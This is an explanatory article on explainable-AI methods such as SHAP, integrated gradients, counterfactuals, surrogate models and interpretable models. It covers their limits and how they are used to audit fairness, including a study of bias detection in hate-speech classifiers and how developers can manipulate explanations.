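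Now suppose the ranker doesn't use postcodes, and gives 80 to everyone with experience and 40 to everyone else. In the pool where the two features always go together, interventional SHAP gives 20 points to experience and none to the postcode. Conditional SHAP gives 10 to each, so a feature the model never uses gets half the credit. An assessor who wants to know whether the model uses postcodes should choose the interventional version. The conditional version shows how much information a postcode carries about the score, which can help assessors look for proxies.

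### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed a method for neural networks that uses gradients. A gradient taken only at the case itself can be misleading. If a score rises with experience up to ten years and then stays flat, the gradient for an applicant with 15 years is zero, so experience would get no credit. Integrated gradients avoids this by moving in a straight line from a baseline input *x*′ to the actual input *x* and averaging the gradients along the way:

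attributionᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × average gradient of feature *i* along the line

The attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for a baseline, which is usually something neutral, such as a black image. This property is called *completeness*. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient calculations for each explanation.

If the two features in the ranker example could vary smoothly between absent and present, with the score following 40 + 20*E* + 10*P* + 10*EP*, integrated gradients would give 25 and 15, the same as the Shapley values, but the two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. For the inputs 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because only that one limits the output.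 The Shapley method gives half to each. The researchers call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

They also claimed that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later researchers found counterexamples to this claim, and prove that the method is unique under other sets of properties. Such proofs are useful for comparing methods, but they do not show whether the properties suit an assessor's question.

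### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to a case that would have changed the outcome, such as "you would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these for people affected by automated decisions, who might want to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. To find one, software repeatedly alters the input, looking for the version closest to the original, by some measure of distance, that gets the desired outcome.

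An explanation can serve one of these aims better than another. Suppose the ranker's cut-off is 70, and an experienced applicant scores 60 but would score 80 with a different postcode. This counterfactual is useless as career advice but might be very useful to a lawyer. Anyone with query access can confirm it by submitting the application with the postcode changed, which makes a single counterfactual easier to check than an attribution.

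Choosing among the many possible changes is difficult. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person. One borrower might easily pay off $1,000, while another might find that impossible but could more easily find a better-paid job. The software accounts for such differences only if someone builds them into the distance measure.

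### Global surrogates

A *global surrogate* is a simple model that imitates a complicated one across many cases. An assessor might collect the ranker's decisions on 10,000 applications, then train a short decision tree to predict those decisions instead of the applicants' real performance. The tree is easy to read, and the assessor can measure how often it agrees with the ranker. Auditors also use surrogates to study systems whose workings are secret.

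Rudin argues that a surrogate that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong for the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are. Even perfect agreement would not prove that the two models use the same features. Her example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history but not race. Because these features are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well with a rule based on race. Someone who took that rule as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

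She suggests that ProPublica made this mistake with the COMPAS risk scores when it fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. This is a fair criticism of claims about how COMPAS works, but it doesn't affect ProPublica's comparison of false positive rates, which didn't use a surrogate model.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Assessors usually can't check an explanation against a known correct one, because they don't already know how the model works. One common test is *deletion*, in which the assessor removes the features with the largest attributions and checks whether the score falls sharply. In the ranker example, removing only experience lowers the score by 30, from 80 to 50, and removing only the postcode lowers it by 20, to 60. The attributions of 25 and 15 rank the two features correctly, but the falls add up to 50 rather than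 40 because removing either feature also removes the bonus for having both.

Sundararajan and colleagues identified a more basic problem with deletion. An image with its most important pixels altered may be unlike any the network was trained on, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Researchers who are able to retrain the model can do so without the deleted features, but the result then describes a new model rather than the one in use.

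*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested *saliency maps*, which are pictures that highlight the pixels an explanation method identifies as important. The researchers replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random ones, working through 17 blocks from the output end to the input end. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a faithful map should have changed completely. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network was random. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

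Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the originals. A person looking at the picture could easily have accepted it as an explanation, even though the network no longer recognised birds.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, which could wrongly suggest that the network had learned to recognise digits.

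*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that these results depend on the images and the task. Its tests used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and produced clearly different maps for a random network. A failed check may therefore reflect the task as much as the method. Passing is also limited evidence that a method is accurate, because a map can change when the model changes and still be wrong both times.

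Researchers can test explanation methods by adding a feature to the data, such as a watermark, whose relation to the correct label they control. *Feature salience* (2026) compared five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, on test images with and without a watermark. It concluded that attributions depend on how visually prominent a feature is, not on how informative it is for the task. Rudin describes a network that responded to the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient, and thinks an explanation method would have revealed this. But if these methods highlight prominent marks whether or not they are informative, a highlighted word is weak evidence that the model relies on it. Covering the word and running the model again would be a better test.

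### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients can be uninformative about how a model behaves near a case. The theorems apply to any method that is complete and *linear*. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get on its own.

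Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income alone. An applicant who earns $50,000 scores 60, and a baseline applicant who earns $20,000 scores 40. Completeness requires the attribution for income to equal the difference, +20, however the score changes between those two incomes. In one possible model, the score rises steadily with income, including above $50,000. In another, it climbs to 70 at $40,000 and then falls, passing through 60 at $50,000. A pay rise would raise the applicant's score in the first model and lower it in the second, but the attribution is +20 in both. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

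The theorems rest on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around the case being explained and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour the user asks about with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models. The proofs cover continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the proofs could be adapted to discrete features with more than a few values.

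The main theorem treats the user as someone running a test with two possible conclusions, such as "raising this feature raises the score" and "raising it lowers the score". *Specificity* is the guaranteed chance of reaching the first conclusion when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the guaranteed chance of reaching the second when that is true. Guaranteed means in the worst case, over every model in the family. For any rule based only on the attribution:

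sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss, which ignores the model, has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each. Always choosing the second conclusion gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Attributions are "no better than random guessing" in the sense that they aren't guaranteed to do better than guessing. A particular model may still be simple enough for its attributions to lead to the right conclusion, but the user can't learn this from the attributions.

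Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three tasks. The first is finding out whether small changes in a feature affect the output. The second is *recourse*, telling a person whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result. The third is detecting *spurious features*, inputs such as a watermark that should not affect the output. For very small changes, the plain gradient is reliable, unlike SHAP and integrated gradients, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline.

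The researchers also tested real networks, because a worst-case result might not matter much if bad cases were rare in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied single features by up to 10% of their range and compared the model's actual behaviour with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment on recourse and spurious features. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The experiments suggest that the theorem matters in practice, though the datasets were small and standard, so the error rates may not carry over to a commercial lending model.

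### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model repeatedly to answer that question. If an applicant wants to know whether another year of experience would help, an assessor can submit the same application with another year of experience. To test whether a feature matters anywhere within a range, the assessor tries *n* random values and looks for a noticeable change in the output. This never raises a false alarm, and the chance of detecting a real effect is at least:

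1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

Here *ε* is the smallest change in output that matters, *δ* is the size of the range, and *L* is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels covered by a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of sensitive models.

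The guarantee depends on *L*, the limit on how quickly the model's output can change, which an assessor with only query access doesn't know. An accept-or-reject decision has no such limit because it jumps at the cut-off, so the assessor should ask for the underlying score. Twenty thousand queries may also be expensive, or a vendor may block them. Still, each query shows how the model responds to a particular input, and the assessor can describe exactly which changes they tested.

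### When methods disagree

Explanation methods can give different results for the same prediction, which makes the choice between them matter more. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had found that methods disagreed. The interviewees compared explanations by checking whether they had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs, but didn't expect the numbers to match.

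Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures and compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network trained on seven features from the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank.

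The strongest and weakest agreement between methods both occurred on images. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Some of the disagreement may therefore depend on how finely the analyst divides the input.

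Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons people gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition defeats much of the purpose of an audit, because an explanation that exposes unexpected behaviour will seem wrong. When asked about their everyday work, 12 of 14 people (86%) described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements between explanations, though this sample is too small to estimate a rate for the profession.

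*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. A bank that had to tell customers the main reason for a refusal could give a different reason depending on which method it used.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept the classifier fixed and grouped people's ages into bands. This changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94%, depending on the experiment, had a large change in their SHAP attributions without any change in class. Grouping the ages had altered both the case and the baseline SHAP was using, so these changes were not a malfunction. LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much when the researchers reran it. In four of the six experiments,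 grouping affected LIME's raw attribution for age no more than a rerun did.

Sarpong and Commey argue that when two explanation methods conflict, "which is correct?" is usually the wrong question, because the methods rest on different assumptions about baselines, missing features and what counts as nearby. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could make analysts' work easier, but agreement is not evidence of faithfulness, since two methods can be wrong in the same way. Reporting the assumptions is more useful, though it helps only readers who can tell which assumptions fit the decision. Developers can also manipulate explanations.

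### The case for interpretable models

To avoid these problems, Rudin recommends using models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining opaque ones. One kind is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also describe generalised additive models, which replace each weight with a curve, so the effect of experience, for example, can rise steeply at first and then level off. Other kinds include short decision trees, lists of rules and scoring sheets like those doctors use.

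Rudin's central argument is that a post hoc explanation of an opaque model must differ from the model somewhere. If it matched everywhere, it would be an equivalent model that people could read, and nobody would need the original. She also argues that accuracy doesn't usually require opacity, because simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones on tabular data with meaningful features. When her team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than switching algorithms did.

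COMPAS is her main example. It uses more than 130 items of information, and Rudin notes that a 1% rate of typing errors would put at least one mistake in most questionnaires (the arithmetic gives about 73%). An algorithm called CORELS produced a rule list that predicts arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of three conditions:

- male and aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
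- more than three prior offences

On the Broward County data, the rules had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS. A defendant can check them by hand, and a critic can see at once that they treat young men and young women differently.

Such rules are difficult to find because the number of possible lists is enormous. CORELS searches for the list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus *λ* times the number of rules. If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found that those designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train. Rudin considers the business model a bigger obstacle, because a vendor can hardly charge per use for three rules that fit on a card.

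Mumuni and Mumuni present the conventional view that more accurate models are generally less interpretable, though they accept that simple models can compete on simple problems. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which interpretable models were only slightly less accurate than opaque ones.

The loss in performance from using an interpretable model depends on the data and on which one the developer tries. *XNNTab* (2025) compared three opaque and three interpretable models on seven datasets, using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and the true positive rate. On one dataset, the best interpretable model scored slightly higher than every opaque one. On the other six, it scored between 0.004 and 0.064 lower than the best opaque model. Logistic regression, the simplest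 interpretable model, did far worse on several datasets, scoring 0.476 on one where the best opaque model scored 0.942.

Some newer models come close to the accuracy of opaque ones by using a looser definition of "interpretable". *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 82.87% on 55 datasets, compared with 83.33% for the best version of the opaque model it builds on. The model bases each prediction on a weighted combination of known cases, so a loan officer could see which past borrowers counted most. But a neural network calculates how similar borrowers are using 512 learned numbers for each, and these numbers are no easier to interpret than those in the opaque model.

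Even a linear model can mislead when features are correlated. Suppose everyone in the training data started work at 22, so experience always equals age minus 22. The formulas 2 × experience and experience + age − 22 then give the same scores for all of them, though the first ignores age and the second gives it as much weight as experience. For a career-changer aged 40 with three years' experience, the first gives 6 and the second 21. Reading the model's formula shows what it computes, but not whether the data justified choosing that formula over the other.

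*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin that a local explanation can be useful even if it is incomplete, as long as people test it and state its limits. It compares such explanations to expert judgement, which science relies on even though it is fallible. This argument is reasonable for finding faults, where an explanation only has to suggest something to check, as LIME's did with the newsgroup classifier. It is less convincing when the explanation is the only reason a rejected applicant will receive.

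Rudin's argument applies best to credit, hiring and welfare models that work from tables of data. It applies less well to a language model that reads whole résumés, because nobody has a short list of rules that can do the same job. She also proposes that anyone introducing an opaque model for a high-stakes decision should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, which would suit both situations. A buyer could then judge whether the extra accuracy justifies using a model that nobody can interpret.

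## Using explanations to detect unfair decisions

Many people hope that an explanation method will expose a system that judges applicants by sex or race, or by a proxy such as a postcode. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposed a test for this. The assessor calculates the SHAP value of the protected attribute for every applicant and averages the absolute values. If the average is near zero, the assessor concludes that the system satisfies demographic parity (equal selection rates), and if it is well above zero, that the system doesn't. The test is easy to run, but either conclusion can be wrong.

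### Why attribution to a protected attribute proves little

A ranking model that never receives an applicant's sex gives it an attribution of zero, even if the model rejects many women for gaps in their work history. Removing the influence of sex from an existing model may also change very little. In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) trained a model on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for using sex. The attribution to sex fell to zero, but more than 98% of the predictions stayed the same, and the gap between men and women shrank only from 19.3 to 18.4 percentage points. The retrained model relied more on marital status and on a "relationship" feature, whose values include "husband" and "wife".

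A high attribution for a protected attribute does not prove harm, because the model may be using the attribute to correct for a disadvantage. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, give the example of admission tests, where people who can pay for coaching and retakes get higher scores. Suppose that, as a result, applicants from group B score ten points lower than equally able applicants from group A. A model that adds ten points for members of B gives group membership a large attribution, but it treats equally able people more alike than a model that ignores group membership. The COMPAS high-risk label overstated women's risk relative to men's, so a version that took account of sex might well have been fairer to women. The law may still forbid such a correction, as American employment law forbids separate cut-off scores for different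 groups.

A protected attribute may also affect a score without changing the decision. Suppose applicants need 70 points for an interview and a model deducts five points for being a woman. A woman who would otherwise score 72 loses her interview, but one who would otherwise score 40 would be rejected anyway. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested whether attributions can be used to identify the decisions that protected features change. The audit replaced each person's protected features with those of the favoured group, scored the person again and checked whether the decision changed.

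Barach measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed decision ranks above an unchanged one. Ranking people by the share of attribution that went to protected features gave an AUC of 0.265, much worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. Ranking them by how far the score moved in the audit gave 0.963. The comparison favors the second ranking, since the same audit defined which decisions had changed. Barach also designed the method for hiring but tested it on census incomes and COMPAS scores. Still, the result is a good reason not to rank cases for review by attribution alone.

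### Dividing a gap among features

Shapley values are more useful for assessing fairness when assessors use them to split the difference between groups' average scores among the features, instead of splitting a single person's score. Suppose a ranker gives everyone 40 points, then adds 20 for relevant experience and 10 for a favoured postcode. If group A averages 60 points and group B averages 53, assessors can work out how much of the 7-point gap comes from experience and how much from postcode.

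| Feature | Points | Share of A with it | Share of B with it | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 20 | 60% | 50% | 20 × 0.10 = 2 |
| Favoured postcode | 10 | 80% | 30% | 10 × 0.50 = 5 |

Experience affects any one applicant's score more than the postcode does, but the postcode accounts for five points of the seven-point gap between the groups. An explanation of individual scores could easily lead a developer to look at the wrong feature.

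When features interact, Begley and colleagues use the same Shapley averaging that SHAP applies to a single score. They define *v*(*S*) as the gap between the groups' average scores when people keep their own values for the features in *S* and receive the other values from randomly chosen people. With no features in *S*, both groups get the same average and the gap is zero. With all of them, it is the real gap. The shares therefore satisfy:

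*φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*ₙ = average score in A − average score in B

Begley and colleagues argue that this prevents anyone from hiding unfairness by manipulating the explanation. Their argument holds only for the total, which is the group difference that an assessor could measure without any explanation. Manipulation can still change the individual shares. In the census experiment, the share for sex fell to zero while the shares for marital status and relationship rose, so an auditor who read only the share for sex would have been misled. The shares also do not show what would happen if the developer removed the postcode, because a retrained ranker might find another proxy.

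Groups with the same average score can be selected at different rates. If everyone in A scores 60, while half of B scores 50 and half 70, both groups average 60, but with a cut-off of 65 the ranker selects nobody from A and half of B. Conversely, individual features can favour different groups without producing a gap in scores, as when experience favours A by five points and another feature favours B by five. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) notes that comparing groups' average SHAP values is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to establish demographic parity, and proposes comparing the whole distribution of attributions in each group. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) calculates a Shapley value for each group, then divides each value among the features. The disparity is the difference between the groups' values, and a feature's contribution to it is the difference between that feature's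 shares in the two groups.

Begley and colleagues suggest comparing how much each feature contributes to accuracy with how much it contributes to the gap. In their census model, marital status contributed the most to accuracy and was also a major source of the gap. A developer can use these figures to weigh the benefit of keeping the feature against its effect on the gap, but someone still has to decide whether marital status is a fair basis for the prediction.

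### Sufficient reasons and hidden proxies

An *abductive explanation* is a set of a person's features that guarantees the decision, but would no longer do so if any feature were removed. To find one, software starts with all the person's features and removes them one at a time. After each removal, it checks whether anyone with the remaining features could get a different decision. If so, it puts the feature back. Removing features in a different order can produce a different explanation for the same decision.

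Suppose a bank lends to anyone with savings, and also to any man with a job. If an employed man with savings gets a loan, the decision has two explanations, "has savings" and "male and employed". He would also have got the loan if he were a woman, because the first explanation applies to women too. For an employed man without savings, the only explanation includes his sex, and he would have been refused if he were a woman. Adnan Darwiche and Auguste Hirth proved that, in general, a decision depends on the protected attribute exactly when every one of its minimal explanations includes that attribute.

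This rule misses proxies. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) addresses this by adding *background knowledge*, a list of constraints that all real people satisfy. Its example uses a German credit dataset in which no woman is both single and borrowing for a car. A man called Yahya gets a good credit rating, and the explanation consists of his age, savings, the length of his last loan, his marital status and the purpose of the loan. The explanation does not mention sex, but Yahya is single and wants a car, so in this dataset it can apply only to men. Sonna and Grastien count such an explanation as a factor of proxy discrimination.

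They also prove that whenever a proxy exists, two systems can make identical decisions about every real person while only one of them is biased under the usual definition. The systems differ only in how they would treat combinations of features that nobody has. A search for explicit use of sex can therefore flag only one of them, even though both treat every actual applicant the same way.

The method depends heavily on the constraints. A single woman applying for a car loan would break the rule that makes Yahya's explanation suspicious. Small datasets will also produce false rules. If only four people match an explanation and half of all applicants are men, there is a one in eight chance that all four are the same sex. And Yahya's case alone does not show that the bank refuses women who are equally likely to repay. Sonna and Grastien plan for this by matching people of equal "aptitude" across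 groups, but someone has to supply the matching.

Checking every possible person is feasible with ten yes-or-no features, which give 1,024 combinations, but not with the text of a résumé. Neural networks need more elaborate tools. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes one called HyFair, which requires access to a network's weights. It searches for people whose results vary widely when only their protected attributes change. In one test on census data with 90 possible combinations of protected attributes, the worst case found in each run had an average of 17.8 distinct levels of output for a person whose other details stayed the same. HyFair then samples similar people and fits a decision tree that gives the conditions under which the network is this sensitive to protected attributes. A developer can act on such rules more easily than on thousands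 of separate cases. Using them to repair the network cut the number of discriminatory cases from 2,245 to about 770.

### A large test on hate-speech detection

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test so far of whether attributions can be used to detect biased decisions made by language models. The models classified online comments from two datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, as toxic or not. The comments mentioned Black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. The researchers left out comments with slurs because a slur is reasonable evidence of toxicity.

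The team tested five models. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, as classifiers, and asked three small chat models, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, a written question about each comment. They used 16 variants of 11 attribution methods to explain the results.

For each comment, the researchers recorded the largest attribution given to an identity word, such as "Muslim", and called this the model's reliance on such words. They then swapped the word for those of other groups and measured the change in the model's confidence in its original verdict:

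individual unfairness = |*f*(original) − average of *f*(swapped versions)|

If a model is 70% sure that a comment about Muslims is toxic, but only 50% sure when the comment is about Christians and 60% when it is about Jews, the unfairness is 70 − 55 = 15 percentage points, where 55 is the average for the other two groups. If explanations can detect bias, reliance and unfairness should rise together. The table gives the correlation between them for comments about race in Civil Comments, and a standard measure of faithfulness, which is how much the model's confidence falls when the assessor masks the words that the explanation method ranks highest.

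| Explanation method | BERT: correlation | BERT: faithfulness | Qwen3-4B: correlation | Qwen3-4B: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring sign | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22.48 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 13.16 | 0.27 | 20.05 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 4.50 | 0.14 | 10.34 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 4.82 | 0.32 | 12.30 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 11.49 |
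| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.08 | not tested | not tested |

*Occlusion* removes a word and records how the output changes. *Attention* uses the weights the model gives to different words when it combines their information. Gradient methods produce many numbers for each word. The "L2" variant measures their overall size, while the "mean" variant lets positive and negative numbers cancel out. Switching from L2 to mean lowered the correlation on BERT from 0.50 to 0.06. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mean variants do badly because they have to get the direction of each word's effect right.

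Wang and colleagues conclude that the best methods detect biased predictions effectively. This describes the BERT results fairly but overstates those for Qwen3-4B, where even the highest correlation, 0.32, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness. A weak correlation can still help in choosing which cases to review. When the researchers flagged the half of Qwen3-4B's predictions with the highest L2 gradient scores, unfairness averaged 5.02 percentage points among the flagged predictions and 0.09 among the rest.

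Asking a language model to spot the bias worked less well. Qwen3-4B labelled only 86 of its own 4,000 predictions as biased, and those were fairer on average than the others. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, flagged 399, with an average unfairness of 4.42 points compared with 2.35 for the rest. The L2 gradient method flagged five times as many predictions as GPT-OSS-120B, and their average unfairness was still higher.

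Faithfulness was a poor guide to which methods detect bias. On BERT, DecompX had the best faithfulness score in the study but a correlation of only 0.40, while the version of occlusion that ignores signs had one of the worst faithfulness scores and the highest correlation. The two tests measure different things, since the faithfulness test masks words and covers the whole comment, while the bias test only swaps identity words. An auditor should therefore validate an explanation method on the specific kind of bias being investigated.

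It is often simpler to swap the identity words and measure the unfairness directly. Anyone who can list those words can usually do this with one or two extra runs of the model. Occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B because it reran the model for many words, while gradients took 0.24 seconds. Explanations have a clearer advantage when a swap would make nonsense of the text, as when "Muslim" becomes "Christian" in a comment about Ramadan. But the study cannot show how well explanations work in such cases, because it used swaps as the ground truth.

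#### Choosing and repairing models

Explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each classifier and four prompts for each chat model, including some designed to reduce bias. They used each explanation method to rank these options by average reliance on identity words in a small validation set, then checked the ranking against individual unfairness in the test set. No explanation method consistently did as well as measuring unfairness on the validation set. For the chat models, that measurement ranked all four prompts perfectly.

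This is probably because attempts to reduce bias also change the attributions, so a score of 0.2 in one model may not mean the same as 0.2 in another. Differences in reliance between groups also did not predict gaps in accuracy or error rates. Measuring these gaps directly was no better here, since gaps in the validation set did not predict gaps in the test set either.

The researchers had more success when they used explanations during training to penalize the model for relying on identity words. With integrated gradients on BERT, the gap in false negative rates between comments about Black and white people fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell by one point. But the method did not reduce the gap in false positive rates. Even the version chosen for its small gap on that measure had a gap of 3.3 points, compared with 1.0 before, an increase that a developer who reported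 only false negatives would miss.

Wang and colleagues found similar patterns when they used explanations to detect bias in one other task, judging the sentiment of tweets, and in two other language models. They excluded models that write out their reasoning before answering, because attributions for these models go mostly to the reasoning rather than the comment. The results may therefore not apply to many systems that organisations now deploy.

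### What developers, auditors and affected people can expect

People hope explanations will promote fairness in several ways, and some of these hopes are much better supported than others. Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles and sorted the articles' statements into seven claims. In the table, "formal fairness" means fairness as a metric defines it.

| Claim about explanations | Who would benefit most | Main difficulty |
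|---|---|---|
| They help achieve fairness in general | Nobody in particular | The claim leaves open which kind of fairness, and for whom |
| They let people report on formal fairness | Auditors | Low reliance on an attribute does not establish equal outcomes |
| They reveal the sources of unfairness | Developers | The answer depends on which differences count as unfair |
| They help reduce unfairness | Developers | Proxies may remain, or the model may get worse for a minority |
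| They inform human judgement of fairness | Auditors and affected people | A misleading explanation leads to a wrong judgement |
| They make people feel fairly treated | Affected people | People may come to trust an unfair system |
| They let people apply their own idea of fairness | Staff who use the system | Explanations may not show which decisions to overrule |

Developers have the most to gain from explanations because they can test what they suggest. If the Shapley shares point to postcodes as a source of the gap, developers can retrain the ranker without postcodes and measure the gap again. But they can also do harm by following an explanation too literally. Deck and colleagues note that hateful language differs between target groups, so a model forced to ignore the group may learn the patterns that suit the majority and perform worse on everyone else.

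Auditors who care only about outcomes may not need explanations, since they can compute selection and error rates from the decisions. Explanations become relevant when the audit concerns how the system decides, for example whether it uses a forbidden feature. But the company under audit often chooses the explanation method, and different methods can give different answers. Deck and colleagues also point out that several models may perform about equally well but have different explanations, which lets a company pick the model whose explanation looks best.

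People affected by a decision need enough information to challenge it. Pi (2023), in *Beyond XAI*, notes that US law entitles people refused credit to the main reasons, but that nobody has settled what counts as adequate information about an automated decision. Critics also object that a right to contest leaves the work to the person who was harmed. An individual explanation is a weak basis for a discrimination claim, because a rejected woman cannot tell from her own score whether the ranker treats men with the same record differently. She would need to compare her result with those of other applicants, but she doesn't have the firm's data on them.

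### Manipulated explanations

A developer can make a biased model produce explanations that hide its reliance on a protected attribute. Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 for the explanation methods LIME and SHAP, as Pi recounts. Both methods rely on altered copies of a case, and the developer can exploit the fact that a model may treat these artificial inputs differently from real ones.

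A company can also manipulate explanations without using artificial inputs. It can explain its system with a surrogate model and choose the surrogate that looks fairest, or retrain the system to suppress the attribution to an attribute, as in the census experiment. Deck and colleagues describe work proving that a person who receives a single explanation from a remote system cannot detect whether it is truthful. They also report an experiment suggesting that providers have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to reveal unfair treatment, because it attracts the fewest complaints.

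Researchers are still working on defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one for LIME and SHAP. The results of Wang and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. After they trained BERT to rely less on identity words, occlusion and most of the L2 methods still identified the predictions with the most individual unfairness. Attention-based explanations became much worse at this, especially when the training had targeted attention. But this training was an honest attempt to reduce bias, and a developer who knew which detection method the auditor would use could train against that method too.

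In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that explanations of a finished model can never certify that its reasoning is fair, because this requires causal assumptions that data about inputs and outputs cannot supply. Even if they are right, an explanation can still reveal a fault, because an auditor can confirm a suspicious attribution by other means. The main danger is treating an explanation that shows no problem as proof that the model is fair. Group metrics computed from the system's real decisions are a useful safeguard because a company cannot change them by altering the explanation, although it could still falsify the records.

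### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

An explanation method can be less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a ranker on 94% of applications from group A (846 of 900) but only 54% from group B (54 of 100). Its overall agreement is still 90%. Members of B who follow its advice may waste their effort, and an auditor who relies on it will understand B's rejections less well than A's.

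Popoola and Sheppard trace such differences to three causes. The training data may contain too few people from a group for the model to represent them well. The explanation method may fit the model poorly in the region where that group's cases lie. Finally, the explanations may be equally accurate but harder for one group to act on. For example, "Earn $5,000 more" is easier to follow for someone whose employer offers overtime than for someone caring for children.

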